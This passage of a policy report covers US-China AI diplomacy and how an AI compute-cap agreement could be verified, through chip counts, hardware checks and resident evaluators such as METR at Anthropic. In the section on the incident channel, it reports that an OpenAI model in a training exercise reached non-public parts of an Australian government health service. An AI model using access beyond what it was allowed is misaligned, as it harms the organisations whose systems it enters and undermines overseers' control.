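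The clearest evidence of public support for a treaty with monitoring comes from the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025). The program gave 1,202 adults a briefing and arguments on both sides, then asked about a treaty banning weapons that use AI to fire on targets autonomously, with a UN agency to monitor and enforce the ban. Of those surveyed, 74 per cent supported the treaty, including 75 per cent of Republicans and 77 per cent of Democrats. But a ban on one kind of weapon is much narrower than limits on frontier AI. And because every respondent read about the version with monitoring, the result can't show whether monitoring made the treaty more popular.

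Chinese opinion is harder to measure because people may be careful about what they tell a pollster. *Threat and Opportunity* (Zeller, Sexton and Liu, 2026), based on a survey of 2,506 people for the Carter Center and Emory University between October 2025 and January 2026, found negative views of the United States. According to The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won't retreat from US trade war* (2026), 73 per cent considered the United States a threat to China's national security. Yet the Carter Center reports that the public still saw room for cooperation. *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* (Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a spring 2025 survey only 17 per cent regarded the United States as a friend, but a majority wanted Beijing to combine cooperation with containment.

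These surveys concern relations with the United States in general. On AI itself, the Jamestown Foundation's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI* found that 43 per cent of students at leading universities opposed a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large-scale systems, while 35 per cent supported one. The question came from an open letter of March 2023, and AI has advanced so much since then that the answers may well have changed. A pause is also a more sweeping measure than an agreement with limits and inspections.

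To find out whether verification increases support, pollsters would need to describe the same American-Chinese agreement to everyone and vary only how it would be verified. They should include a version in which Chinese inspectors visit American data centres, because voters might welcome inspections of China but dislike the inspections of American companies that China would demand in return, much as American officials did in 1987. In the YouGov poll, 53 per cent opposed American companies sharing AI research with Chinese ones and 10 per cent supported it, whereas more people supported than opposed sharing medical research.

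## Technical studies: what could be checked in an AI agreement

Chinese inspectors visiting an American data centre could count its chips, but they could not tell by looking whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions. Before deciding whether to admit inspectors, each government needs to know what they could learn about compliance and what else they would find out.

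Two long studies cover most of this topic. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, asked how the United States and China could each check the other. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, looked for ways to check rules on the largest AI projects without exposing developers' secrets. Both teams assume that a rich and skilled government may try to cheat, which is reasonable for a treaty between these two countries. But Scher and Thiergart also assume that leaders badly want an agreement, so their study cannot show whether real governments would accept the checks.

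### What an agreement might limit

Chips are the easiest thing to limit because inspectors can count them. Frontier developers use specialised processors such as Nvidia's H100, and according to Scher and Thiergart, fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones.

A large training run, in which a developer builds a model by processing data on thousands of chips for months, is harder to recognise. Running a finished model for millions of users also uses a lot of power and consists of the same basic arithmetic.

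An agreement could also bar developers from releasing a model widely until it passes safety tests. Outsiders can run tests, but they have to know that the model they test is the one the developer will release. They also need tests that measure the danger, and the science of such tests is still at an early stage.

Military uses are even harder to verify. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could restrict the use of weapons data in training frontier models. But their methods are for work that uses thousands of chips for several months, and they concede that a small model is often enough for a narrow military task.

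For work on that scale, they reduce verification to four questions:

- Did the developer really do the computing work it declared?
- Did that work follow the rules?
- Did the declared data centres do any other large job in secret?
- Are there large collections of chips that nobody declared?

A government that wanted to cheat would choose the violation that inspectors were least likely to detect. If inspectors had a 95 per cent chance of catching a false declaration but only a 30 per cent chance of finding hidden chips, a careful government would hide chips, and the whole system would have about a 30 per cent chance of catching it.

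### How the checks would work

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance with a whole agreement. Three use equipment: security features inside AI chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

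Security features inside the chips would give inspectors the most information. A chip could sign a record of every job it ran. A feature called Confidential Computing could let inspectors test a secret model without seeing it, and the UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined. But the government under inspection would control the building, and perhaps the factory that made the chips. The existing features are also not very secure. According to Intel, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions in 2024. Fixing a hardware flaw could require replacing the chips, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

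Separate devices are easier to secure because engineers can keep them simple and both governments can take samples apart. Recorders on the cables would show whether the traffic between chips matched the declared work, but manufacturers would have to redesign some of their most advanced equipment to capture all of that traffic. Power meters are simpler but less exact. Inspectors would re-run short pieces of the declared work on computers that both governments trusted, then check whether the declared work explained all the power the data centre had used.

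Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model and Google named 1,254 to Gemini, and any of them might reveal a violation. But a government could give a secret project to a small, loyal team, and such a project will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the programming. Employees would also have to believe that their government would not punish them for talking to foreigners, which people in China might reasonably doubt.

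Scher and Thiergart estimated how long it would take to develop each method. Their estimates date from November 2024.

| Method | What must come first | Time | What it reveals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips at declared sites | A register and access for inspectors | Under 1 year | Where the chips are and how many | Misses undeclared chips |
| Slowing the links between groups of chips | Minor changes to network equipment | Under 1 year | Very little, and no code | Better training methods may get round it |
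| Comparing power and network use with an approved pattern | A short inspection of the code | Under 2 years | Some code, briefly | Inspectors may not see the real code |
| Locating chips by their response time to distant servers | A secret key in each chip that nobody can extract | 2–4 years | Approximate location | A stolen key allows a false location |
| Re-running samples of declared work | Computers that both sides trust | 1–5 years | In principle, only whether the declaration is true | The trusted computers might leak |
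| Putting a secure processor beside each chip | New processors and tamper-proof cases | 2–5 years | In principle, only compliance | Either side may suspect a hidden back door |

Inspectors could also read the code running on the chips. That requires no new technology, but it would expose some of the most valuable secrets either country has.

Leaders who distrust each other have the most reason to want checks that reveal nothing except compliance, but most of those checks are years from being ready. Governments could start counting chips almost immediately, though a count cannot show how the chips are being used. To find that out soon, governments would mostly have to let inspectors see things they would rather hide.

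Slowing the links between chips may be the best way around this. Groups of perhaps 128 chips would keep fast connections among themselves but have only slow ones to everything else. A finished model could still answer questions in text, but thousands of chips could not train a model together efficiently. Inspectors could check the equipment with visits and cameras, without seeing any code. But the limits would hinder permitted work with images and video, and researchers keep finding ways to train models over slower connections.

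### A cap on training compute, compared with counting missiles

Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will train a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, training a model at that limit would take about 32,000 chips 90 days, or 2.9 million chip-days. These numbers are illustrative.

Each government would begin by declaring its data centres, the chips in them and who owns those chips. The INF Treaty also began with lists, but an AI agreement would have to cover far more items. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty, while Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023 alone, according to one estimate that Baker and colleagues cite. An enemy could use a list of data centres to choose targets, but the superpowers accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their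 missile bases were.

Inspectors would then visit the data centres and check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips. If one per cent of the listed chips were missing, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip, whether the list had a hundred thousand chips or a million. Sampling suits chips better than missiles because one hidden SS-20 could destroy a city, while 300 missing chips would need about 26 years to complete a forbidden run.

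Undeclared chips are a harder problem, as undeclared missiles were in 1987. Inspectors could follow new chips from the factory, much as the Americans watched the gate at Votkinsk. But manufacturers have already sold millions of chips that no central register tracks. Scher and Thiergart think searching for secret data centres might work if only those with more than about 50,000 chips mattered. Smaller ones would be too easy to hide, and developers are getting better at training a single model across several sites.

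The comparison with missiles applies only to counting. A destroyed missile needs no further attention, but chips stay in use, so inspectors also have to find out what they are running. The developer would have to show that permitted jobs had taken up so much of its chips' time that too little was left for a forbidden one.

A country with 100,000 chips has 9 million chip-days available every 90 days. If inspectors can account for 95 per cent of them, the remaining 450,000 are far too few for a run at the cap. For a country with a million chips, the missing 5 per cent is 4.5 million chip-days, which is more than enough. Instruments that would verify the cap for a small fleet would therefore fail for a large one. Even the smaller country could complete a forbidden run in a little over a year and a half by spreading it over the unaccounted chip-days in successive 90-day periods.

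Ordinary engineering makes accounts of computing use less exact. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that a developer honestly describes as 10²⁵ operations might have involved 1.5 times as many. A dishonest developer could use the same explanation to cover secret work.

After inspections, officials would have to decide whether the other side had complied. Under the INF Treaty, one banned missile found after the deadline would have proved a violation. Under a compute cap, inspectors might report that they could account for 96 per cent of the chips' time and had seen nothing suspicious in the rest. Baker and colleagues suggest that a government with doubts should first ask for clarification, then investigate, then demand closer monitoring or a temporary shutdown. These steps are sensible, but a government that already expected cheating could treat the unexplained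 4 per cent as evidence of it.

The cap would also weaken over time, unlike a ban on missiles with a certain range. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given model each year, after two years the cap would allow a model that would have needed four times the limit when the leaders signed. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the cap, and Baker and colleagues doubt that any limit could hold back a given capability for ever. They think verification could instead give governments time to prepare defences.

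### Newer research and the first resident evaluators

Recent research has made some of these checks look more practical. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record all the data entering and leaving a group of AI chips. The method would remove one of the hardest requirements, a processor that both sides trust, but it does not deal with undeclared chips.

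*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) surveys ways to track chips and enforce limits on them, assessing technical feasibility but not legal, commercial or sovereignty objections. Such objections led American agencies to retreat from their own inspection proposals in 1987, so a technically feasible method may still be unacceptable.

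Governments could first practise on a smaller problem, such as tracking exported chips. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes checking where exported chips end up by video inspection, including live tours in which an auditor tells the person holding the camera where to go. It presents these checks partly as a test for later international agreements. They would test the equipment usefully but would show little about whether rivals can accept mutual inspection, because only the buyers would have to open their data centres and China would probably see the checks as another part of American export controls.

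The closest arrangement to resident inspection so far is a private one in the United States. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six team members use Anthropic's equipment and work in its offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto their findings, though it can require some redactions.

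METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR on much that they can't check, as governments would have to trust the third-party inspector that Coe and Vaynman proposed.

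Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called embedded evaluators "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments", meaning promises to slow development. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and that some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. The social ties matter less if the aim is only to inform the public, but revocable authority is a serious weakness in anything meant to work like a treaty. By contrast, Moscow could not have sent the American inspectors home from Votkinsk without breaking the INF Treaty.

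Inspectors from a rival state would also pose a much greater security risk. Anthropic can show METR its secrets because METR does not build competing models, and the redactions keep those secrets from companies that do. Redacting a published report would not help if the inspectors worked for the Chinese government, because they would already have seen the evidence. American evaluators in American laboratories would do little to reassure Beijing, which has no particular reason to believe METR. Engineers and lawyers can still learn from the arrangement how to run resident monitoring and which evidence inspectors need.

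### Whether AI is too widely used to inspect

Vaynman and Volpe compared technologies in two ways to see where an agreement is possible. One is how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use without close inspection. The other is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, since the more widely it is used, the more inspectors will learn about things outside the agreement.

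Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Battleships were easy to tell from cargo ships, so the interwar naval treaties did not need inspections of shipyards, which held many other secrets. A uranium enrichment plant can make fuel for power stations or for bombs, but few other things depend on it, and most governments have accepted inspections. States almost never reached agreements in what the two call the "dead zone", where military and civilian uses were hard to tell apart and inspections would expose many other secrets. In the late 1970s, talks on anti-satellite weapons stalled partly because the Soviets wanted the American Space Shuttle counted as one. American officials could not show that it was harmless, and later they feared that inspections of spacecraft would reveal too much.

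Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. A military model may look just like a civilian one from outside, and inspectors who examined it closely could learn about many other weapons and products. Their prediction seems right for AI software. But they tested their theory on weapons and the vehicles that carry them, and left out technologies that only support or improve weapons. Applying it to AI extends it to a kind of technology they did not test.

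Chips are a more hopeful case because a cap on training compute would apply to every large run, whatever its purpose, so inspectors would not have to tell military work from civilian. The INF negotiators made a similar choice when they banned missiles with conventional warheads along with nuclear ones. Inspectors would still have to tell training from other work, and the data centres would still hold the secrets of banks, hospitals and perhaps armed forces. A cap would therefore only partly solve the problem of telling one use from another, and it would do very little to protect secrets unless the methods that reveal only compliance turn out to work.

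Technologies can also become easier to tell apart. When talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964, Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles stood in silos and the space rockets had grown larger. Vaynman and Volpe think this change and better satellites helped make SALT I possible. Engineers might create a similar difference between AI chips by making some that can run a finished model but are very bad at training one. Scher and Thiergart think this might take one to four years, and warn that some existing chips of this type can still train models.

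### Why a pledge on human control is hard to check

A promise to keep humans in control of decisions to use weapons is much harder to verify than a cap on compute. There are no objects to count, and the AI involved may be too small to show up in any accounting of chips.

It is also hard to say what would break the promise. The Pentagon is developing a command system that uses AI to sort and analyse information for commanders, and Fujimoto and Benz note that the plans include nuclear command and control. An officer might give every order personally but choose from options that a machine had prepared in seconds. Two governments could disagree about whether that counted as human control, even if both were honest about what they were doing.

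To check the promise, inspectors would have to study software and procedures inside military command centres, which both countries would be especially reluctant to show a rival. The owner could also change the software as soon as the inspectors left. For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do instead of what they possess, since others can see the effects of an action. That would not help much here, because from outside, a missile launch looks the same whether an officer chose the target or approved a machine's choice without thinking.

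Both governments might keep such a promise anyway, because neither wants a machine to start a war. They could also explain to each other how their officers supervise AI. Fujimoto and Benz recommend considering such confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness instead of agreed limits, because countries are still working out how they want to use AI in their armed forces. But each government would have to judge for itself whether the other's explanation was true.

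## Observed diplomacy: the United States and China on AI, 2024 to 2026

Trump and Xi apparently made a promise of this kind in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in AI talks with China, said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The official Chinese report of the meeting mentions human control of AI but not military decisions.

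American and Chinese leaders or officials have discussed AI at six main meetings since 2024. In 2026 the two governments published separate accounts, and some points appear in only one.

| Meeting | What both sides reported | What only one side reported |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | A first official dialogue on AI | – |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | – |
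| Beijing, 13–15 May 2026 | Talks between the governments on AI | US: a "protocol" to keep powerful models from non-state actors |
| New York, 20 September 2026 | Discussion of AI during trade talks | China: this was the first AI dialogue under the trade consultations |
| Washington, 23–25 September 2026 | A regular dialogue, a channel for AI incidents, and faster work on military crisis communications | China: a memorandum on military crises, and words of support from Trump |
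| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Human control of AI, in different words | US: humans to be involved in military decisions |

By early December 2026 neither government had announced any way of checking whether the other was keeping these promises.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes the Geneva meeting as a discussion of technological risks and global governance. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes it as focused on military uses, and calls it a mismatch. The Americans sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while the Chinese delegation included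 political and foreign policy officials.

The two governments probably wanted different things from the meeting. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Washington treated it as a specialised way to manage risk, whereas Beijing seems to have valued it more as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, as it had valued earlier climate talks.

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, credits the Geneva dialogue with producing this statement. The statement was probably easy for both leaders to make, since neither government was publicly proposing to let a machine make the decision. But in May 2026, sixteen months after Biden left office, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua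 University was still describing it as a consensus that the two countries could build on.

The dialogue itself did not continue. Fudan University points to the change of administration, since the planned second round never got onto the agenda after Trump took office in January 2025. That explains only part of it, because Biden's officials did not hold a second round in the eight months they had after Geneva. The Geneva talks were not yet an institution that could continue without the people who had set it up, and no fixed date obliged the United States and China to talk about AI again. By contrast, India and Pakistan kept exchanging lists of their nuclear sites through a war and a coup, partly because their agreement set a date for the exchange every January.

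The United States and China went more than two years without official talks on AI. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University found this remarkable, given how fast AI was developing and how many incidents involved frontier systems (Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*).

### Beijing, May 2026

On 19 May 2026, four days after Trump left Beijing, the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that the two presidents had held "constructive exchanges on AI" during his visit and agreed to launch a dialogue between their governments. It did not say what the dialogue would cover.

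Bessent told CNBC during the summit that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to make sure that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". He later called the AI talks one of the three most important achievements of the visit. Trump was vaguer, telling reporters on the way home that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails".

As Fudan University points out, Bessent's version moved the subject from military rivalry to a threat both governments face. Criminals and terrorists with powerful models would endanger both countries, and the two governments can agree to keep models away from them without inspecting each other. Bessent's version was also narrower than what China's ambassador, Xie Feng, seemed to have in mind. Before the summit, Xie had urged the two countries to race to the top on safety and to "check brakes before setting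 off".

Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, a timetable that China did not confirm. They took place eighteen weeks after the summit.

The two presidents may not deserve all the credit for restarting the dialogue, even though the freeze lasted until they met. Trade officials on both sides had been discussing AI before the summit, and governments often save agreements for their leaders to announce. Fear of the technology may have mattered as much as the meeting did. Bessent had told Fox Business beforehand that one model had just shown a "step change" in power, and the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing research institute, cited Anthropic's Mythos model that week as a sign of how fast the risks were growing. If both governments were alarmed by the same models, they had a reason to talk whether or not their leaders got on.

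### New York and Washington, September 2026

On 4 September, Chen's *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (2026) reported plans for the first official talks devoted exclusively to AI since Trump's return to office. Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, held the meeting in New York on 20 September, but as part of the eighth round of trade consultations. Bessent said the talks had gone well and had focused on trade and AI, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, mentions AI in its headline but covers it in only one sentence, at the end.

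Four days later the Chinese Commerce Ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* adds that He and Bessent took part as the two sides' lead officials. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that officials discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving each other early warnings.

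One advantage of attaching AI to trade is that the trade teams meet often and already know each other, unlike the Geneva delegations. But it also means that quarrels over tariffs can disrupt the AI talks. Shultz's rule in the 1980s was that other disputes should not stop the arms talks, and that rule is harder to follow when the same people negotiate AI and trade at the same meeting.

Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit three days after the New York talks. He and Trump met in the Oval Office for about 90 minutes on 24 September. The Chinese Foreign Ministry published its account first, and Stan (2026) quotes it at length in *‘Always under human control’*. According to the ministry, Xi told Trump that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths and "not guard against each other", and Trump replied that "AI concerns the future of humanity" and that they should strengthen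 cooperation.

This doesn't sound much like what Trump had posted online a few hours earlier. He wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China felt the same, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department. The White House had published no account of its own by the next morning. Trump may have spoken differently in private, or the ministry may have improved his words. Outsiders cannot tell which, just as they could not tell what Trump and Kim thought of each other in 2018.

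The two governments published the formal results on 25 and 26 September, again as two documents. The American one was the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints its wording next to the Chinese State Council's. The governments agreed to set up a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text applies these to "Super Intelligence" and schedules the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese text applies them to AI and schedules it "in November". CBS News reported that the White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, but the Chinese government continued to call the technology AI.

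The difference in terms is minor if both governments mean the same technology. It would matter more if they ever negotiated limits, because they would have to define which systems the limits covered. The INF Treaty worked partly because both sides agreed on exactly which missiles it banned.

China's Foreign Ministry also said that the two countries had agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises and communicating during them. KSL's *China and US agree to establish AI safety channel*, an Associated Press report, describes the ministry's one-page statement as light on details. The memorandum was about military crises in general, but it could help if an AI system caused one, for example by making an accident look like an attack.

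On 26 September, the day Xi flew home, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He said that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was ahead, and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Within a day of announcing a dialogue about shared risks, he had ruled out much of the openness that an agreement with inspections would need.

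### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent gave a fuller account of the dialogue on 10 November, in remarks prepared for the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and warned that they should have "no illusions" about their differences. This was the most specific public description of the agenda, but it came only from the US side, and China's public summary listed only risks and benefits.

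Trump and Xi then met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI, so that it "always remains under human control". It reports no remarks by Trump on AI and doesn't mention the incident channel or the November dialogue. It also reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship.

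The understanding on military AI therefore rests on what Bessent said the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that AI should not act alone in "major military actions", and that no major operation should begin without a human. The first version would require human involvement when a drone chooses a single target, but the second might not. Either would go further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

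Neither side has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Bessent may have described a real agreement that Beijing preferred not to publicise, or he may have overstated Xi's usual remark about human control. Xi had made nearly the same remark in September, and nobody reported a military agreement then. Until the two governments publish a text, or China confirms Bessent's account, the Lima statement is the firmer commitment.

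### The incident channel and the missing dialogue

The incident channel is the most practical measure the two governments have agreed on, but they have said little about it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff it, what would count as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert. Bessent had said only that each government should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its models.

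Defining an incident is probably the hardest part. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no sign that the model had reached individual patients' records. If an American model did the same to a Chinese ministry, Washington might consider it a minor accident and Beijing might consider it espionage. Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, a government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

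Washington and Moscow have warned each other of missile launches since 1988 under an agreement that avoids this problem, because both agree on what counts as a launch. The agreement kept working after Russia suspended New START. The AI channel might become as durable if officials agreed on a list of events that required a call.

Both governments gave up little by setting up the channel, so its existence is weak evidence of their intentions. Using it would be stronger evidence, because a government that reported a serious accident would be admitting a failure at one of its own laboratories and perhaps showing its rival what its models could do. If China reported an accident that American intelligence had missed, Washington would have a much better reason to believe its next report.

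It is also unclear whether the dialogue due in November took place. On 17 November, two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the two governments had not announced a date for the dialogue, and by early December there was no public report that it had taken place. Officials may have met privately, or they may regard the conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange, since Bessent had said beforehand that the summit would advance the dialogue. The dialogue may also be late, like the talks that Bessent had expected by July.

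### Friendship and export controls

Trump and Xi seem to get on well personally. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a brief hug at the airport, where Xi greeted a foreign leader on arrival for the first time since he took power in 2012. He was returning a courtesy Trump had shown him in September. Trump called Xi "my friend" and told him that their countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge".

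That remark is less reassuring than it sounds because Trump's term ends in January 2029, and even a Chinese official who fully believed the remark would have to plan for the next president. Xi said he would work with Trump to steer relations, but also told him that the key was "concrete action" to carry out what they had already agreed.

Neither leader has shown much trust on AI, if trust means accepting vulnerability. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The most advanced chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, which Bessent called second-tier. Around the time of the Beijing summit, Washington had reportedly approved sales to about ten Chinese companies of up to 75,000 chips each. But the rules required the chips to pass through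 the United States for testing, which raised fears in China of tampering or back doors. Nvidia had delivered none of them by late May, and in November Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders".

Bessent said this was because China wanted to build up its own chip industry. Fudan University also gives this reason, along with the fear of back doors and the conditions attached to American licences. On either account, Beijing was reluctant to depend on equipment its rival had handled. It would have the same suspicion of any device that American engineers proposed to install in Chinese data centres to check an AI agreement.

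Trump refused to "open it up" on the grounds that the United States led by at least a year and perhaps two. Others think the lead is much smaller. Fudan University cites Stanford's AI Index, which put the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one on a popular ranking in March 2026. It also cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in January that leading Chinese models were only months behind. Rankings of released models are weak evidence about the models laboratories have not released, so Trump could be right.

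A country that leads in AI has more secrets to lose to inspectors, as Trump said, but it also has more to gain from a limit that stops its rival catching up. Bessent, by contrast, said in May that the United States was able to discuss AI with China precisely because it was ahead.

Trump's public position on AI risk also changed repeatedly between May and November. In May he was open to guardrails. In September he called fears about AI a hoax and told the United Nations that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control it. In early November he said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. In Shenzhen on 19 November he again opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

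Trump's remarks reflect a consistent position. He has been willing to talk to China, and at times to consider some safeguards, but he has not accepted any international limit on American AI development. Xi has been steadier in tone, calling for human control in both September and November. Keeping to this message has not yet required him to give anything up, so it is weak evidence of what he would do under an agreement with inspections.

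### Whether the new bodies can last

Some analysts see more promise in contacts between officials than in those between the presidents. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing research institute, told the Associated Press that personal diplomacy was important, but that working groups and military contacts suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". This fits the Cold War record, in which inspectors and commissions kept working after Reagan and Gorbachev left office.

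So far the two governments have done more of this work on trade than on AI. In May they agreed to set up a Board of Trade, which held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and its working group on agriculture is due to meet soon. The board's task is to reduce tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. The AI dialogue has no comparable task that both governments have publicly described. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that the two sides might start with something easy, such as farm trade, because early results could build mutual trust. That may be true, but neither government would learn much from farm trade about whether the other would keep a promise on AI.

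The AI talks also depend heavily on a few people. Bessent took on the subject partly because David Sacks left his post as White House AI adviser in March 2026. In 2024 the National Security Council and the State Department ran the talks. If Bessent left, whoever took over the talks might have to start again with He Lifeng, much as Kerry's successors had no one to call in Tehran. A named office with permanent staff on each side would reduce that risk, but neither government has announced one.

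Outside events may test these arrangements soon. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see threats to the détente in the new chip restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington, where the Democrats had just won control of Congress. Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The main items left for that meeting are the tariff cuts and a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027. Neither government has announced an AI agreement for them to sign there.

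## Expert proposals: agreements for leaders who do not trust each other

Specialists in the United States and China have suggested what Trump and Xi, or their successors, could agree on while trust stays low. Some have negotiated with the other side's officials, and others reason from Cold War history. The two countries have never had an AI agreement with inspections, so all of these specialists are guessing to some degree about how one would work.

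The table orders the main proposals by how much trust and access they need.

| Proposal | What a government keeps if the other side cheats | What it loses | After a change of leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel national rules | Safer models at home | Some speed, if its rules slow its own developers | Lasts only if the new leader wants the rules |
| Warnings about incidents | A way to send its own warnings | Time, if it believes a false report | Can last if permanent staff run it |
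| Shared testing methods | Whatever it has learned about testing | Some knowledge of how to find or hide a model's weaknesses | Both sides still know the methods |
| Regular technical meetings | Some idea of who does what on the other side | Secrets, if delegates come to collect them | Can last if the dates are fixed |
| Verified limit on compute | An early warning, if inspectors catch the breach | Part of any lead, and what inspectors have learned | Inspectors can stay, but a new leader can withdraw |
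| Full treaty | The same, plus agreed steps for responding | The same, over a wider range of work | Harder to leave, though Trump left the INF Treaty |

### Rules each country sets for itself

The least demanding proposal is for each government to regulate its own laboratories and tell the other what it is doing. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, calls these "parallel" actions. Brookings adopts his idea and rules out bargaining, so neither side would test or withhold its models only because the other had agreed to do the same. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons fits this pattern because, according to Brookings, Biden and Xi each had his own reasons for following the policy, though they negotiated when and how to announce it.

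The Cold War record of this kind of restraint is mixed. In 1969 Nixon gave up American biological weapons without asking Moscow for anything in return. The Soviet Union later cheated on the treaty banning them, but the United States had already decided it could do without them. A pause in nuclear testing ended worse. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty, but in September 1961 the Soviet Union began a large series of tests, which it must have been preparing during the pause.

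Parallel rules are therefore safest when a government would want them whatever its rival did. Testing models to see whether they help people make biological weapons probably qualifies, since a terrorist could use an American model against Americans. A rule that slowed the training of new models would be much harder to defend if China ignored it.

These rules are also easy to repeal. Biden issued an executive order on AI safety in 2023, and Trump revoked it on the day he returned to office. Legislation would last longer, but Congress would have to pass it.

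### Warnings about accidents

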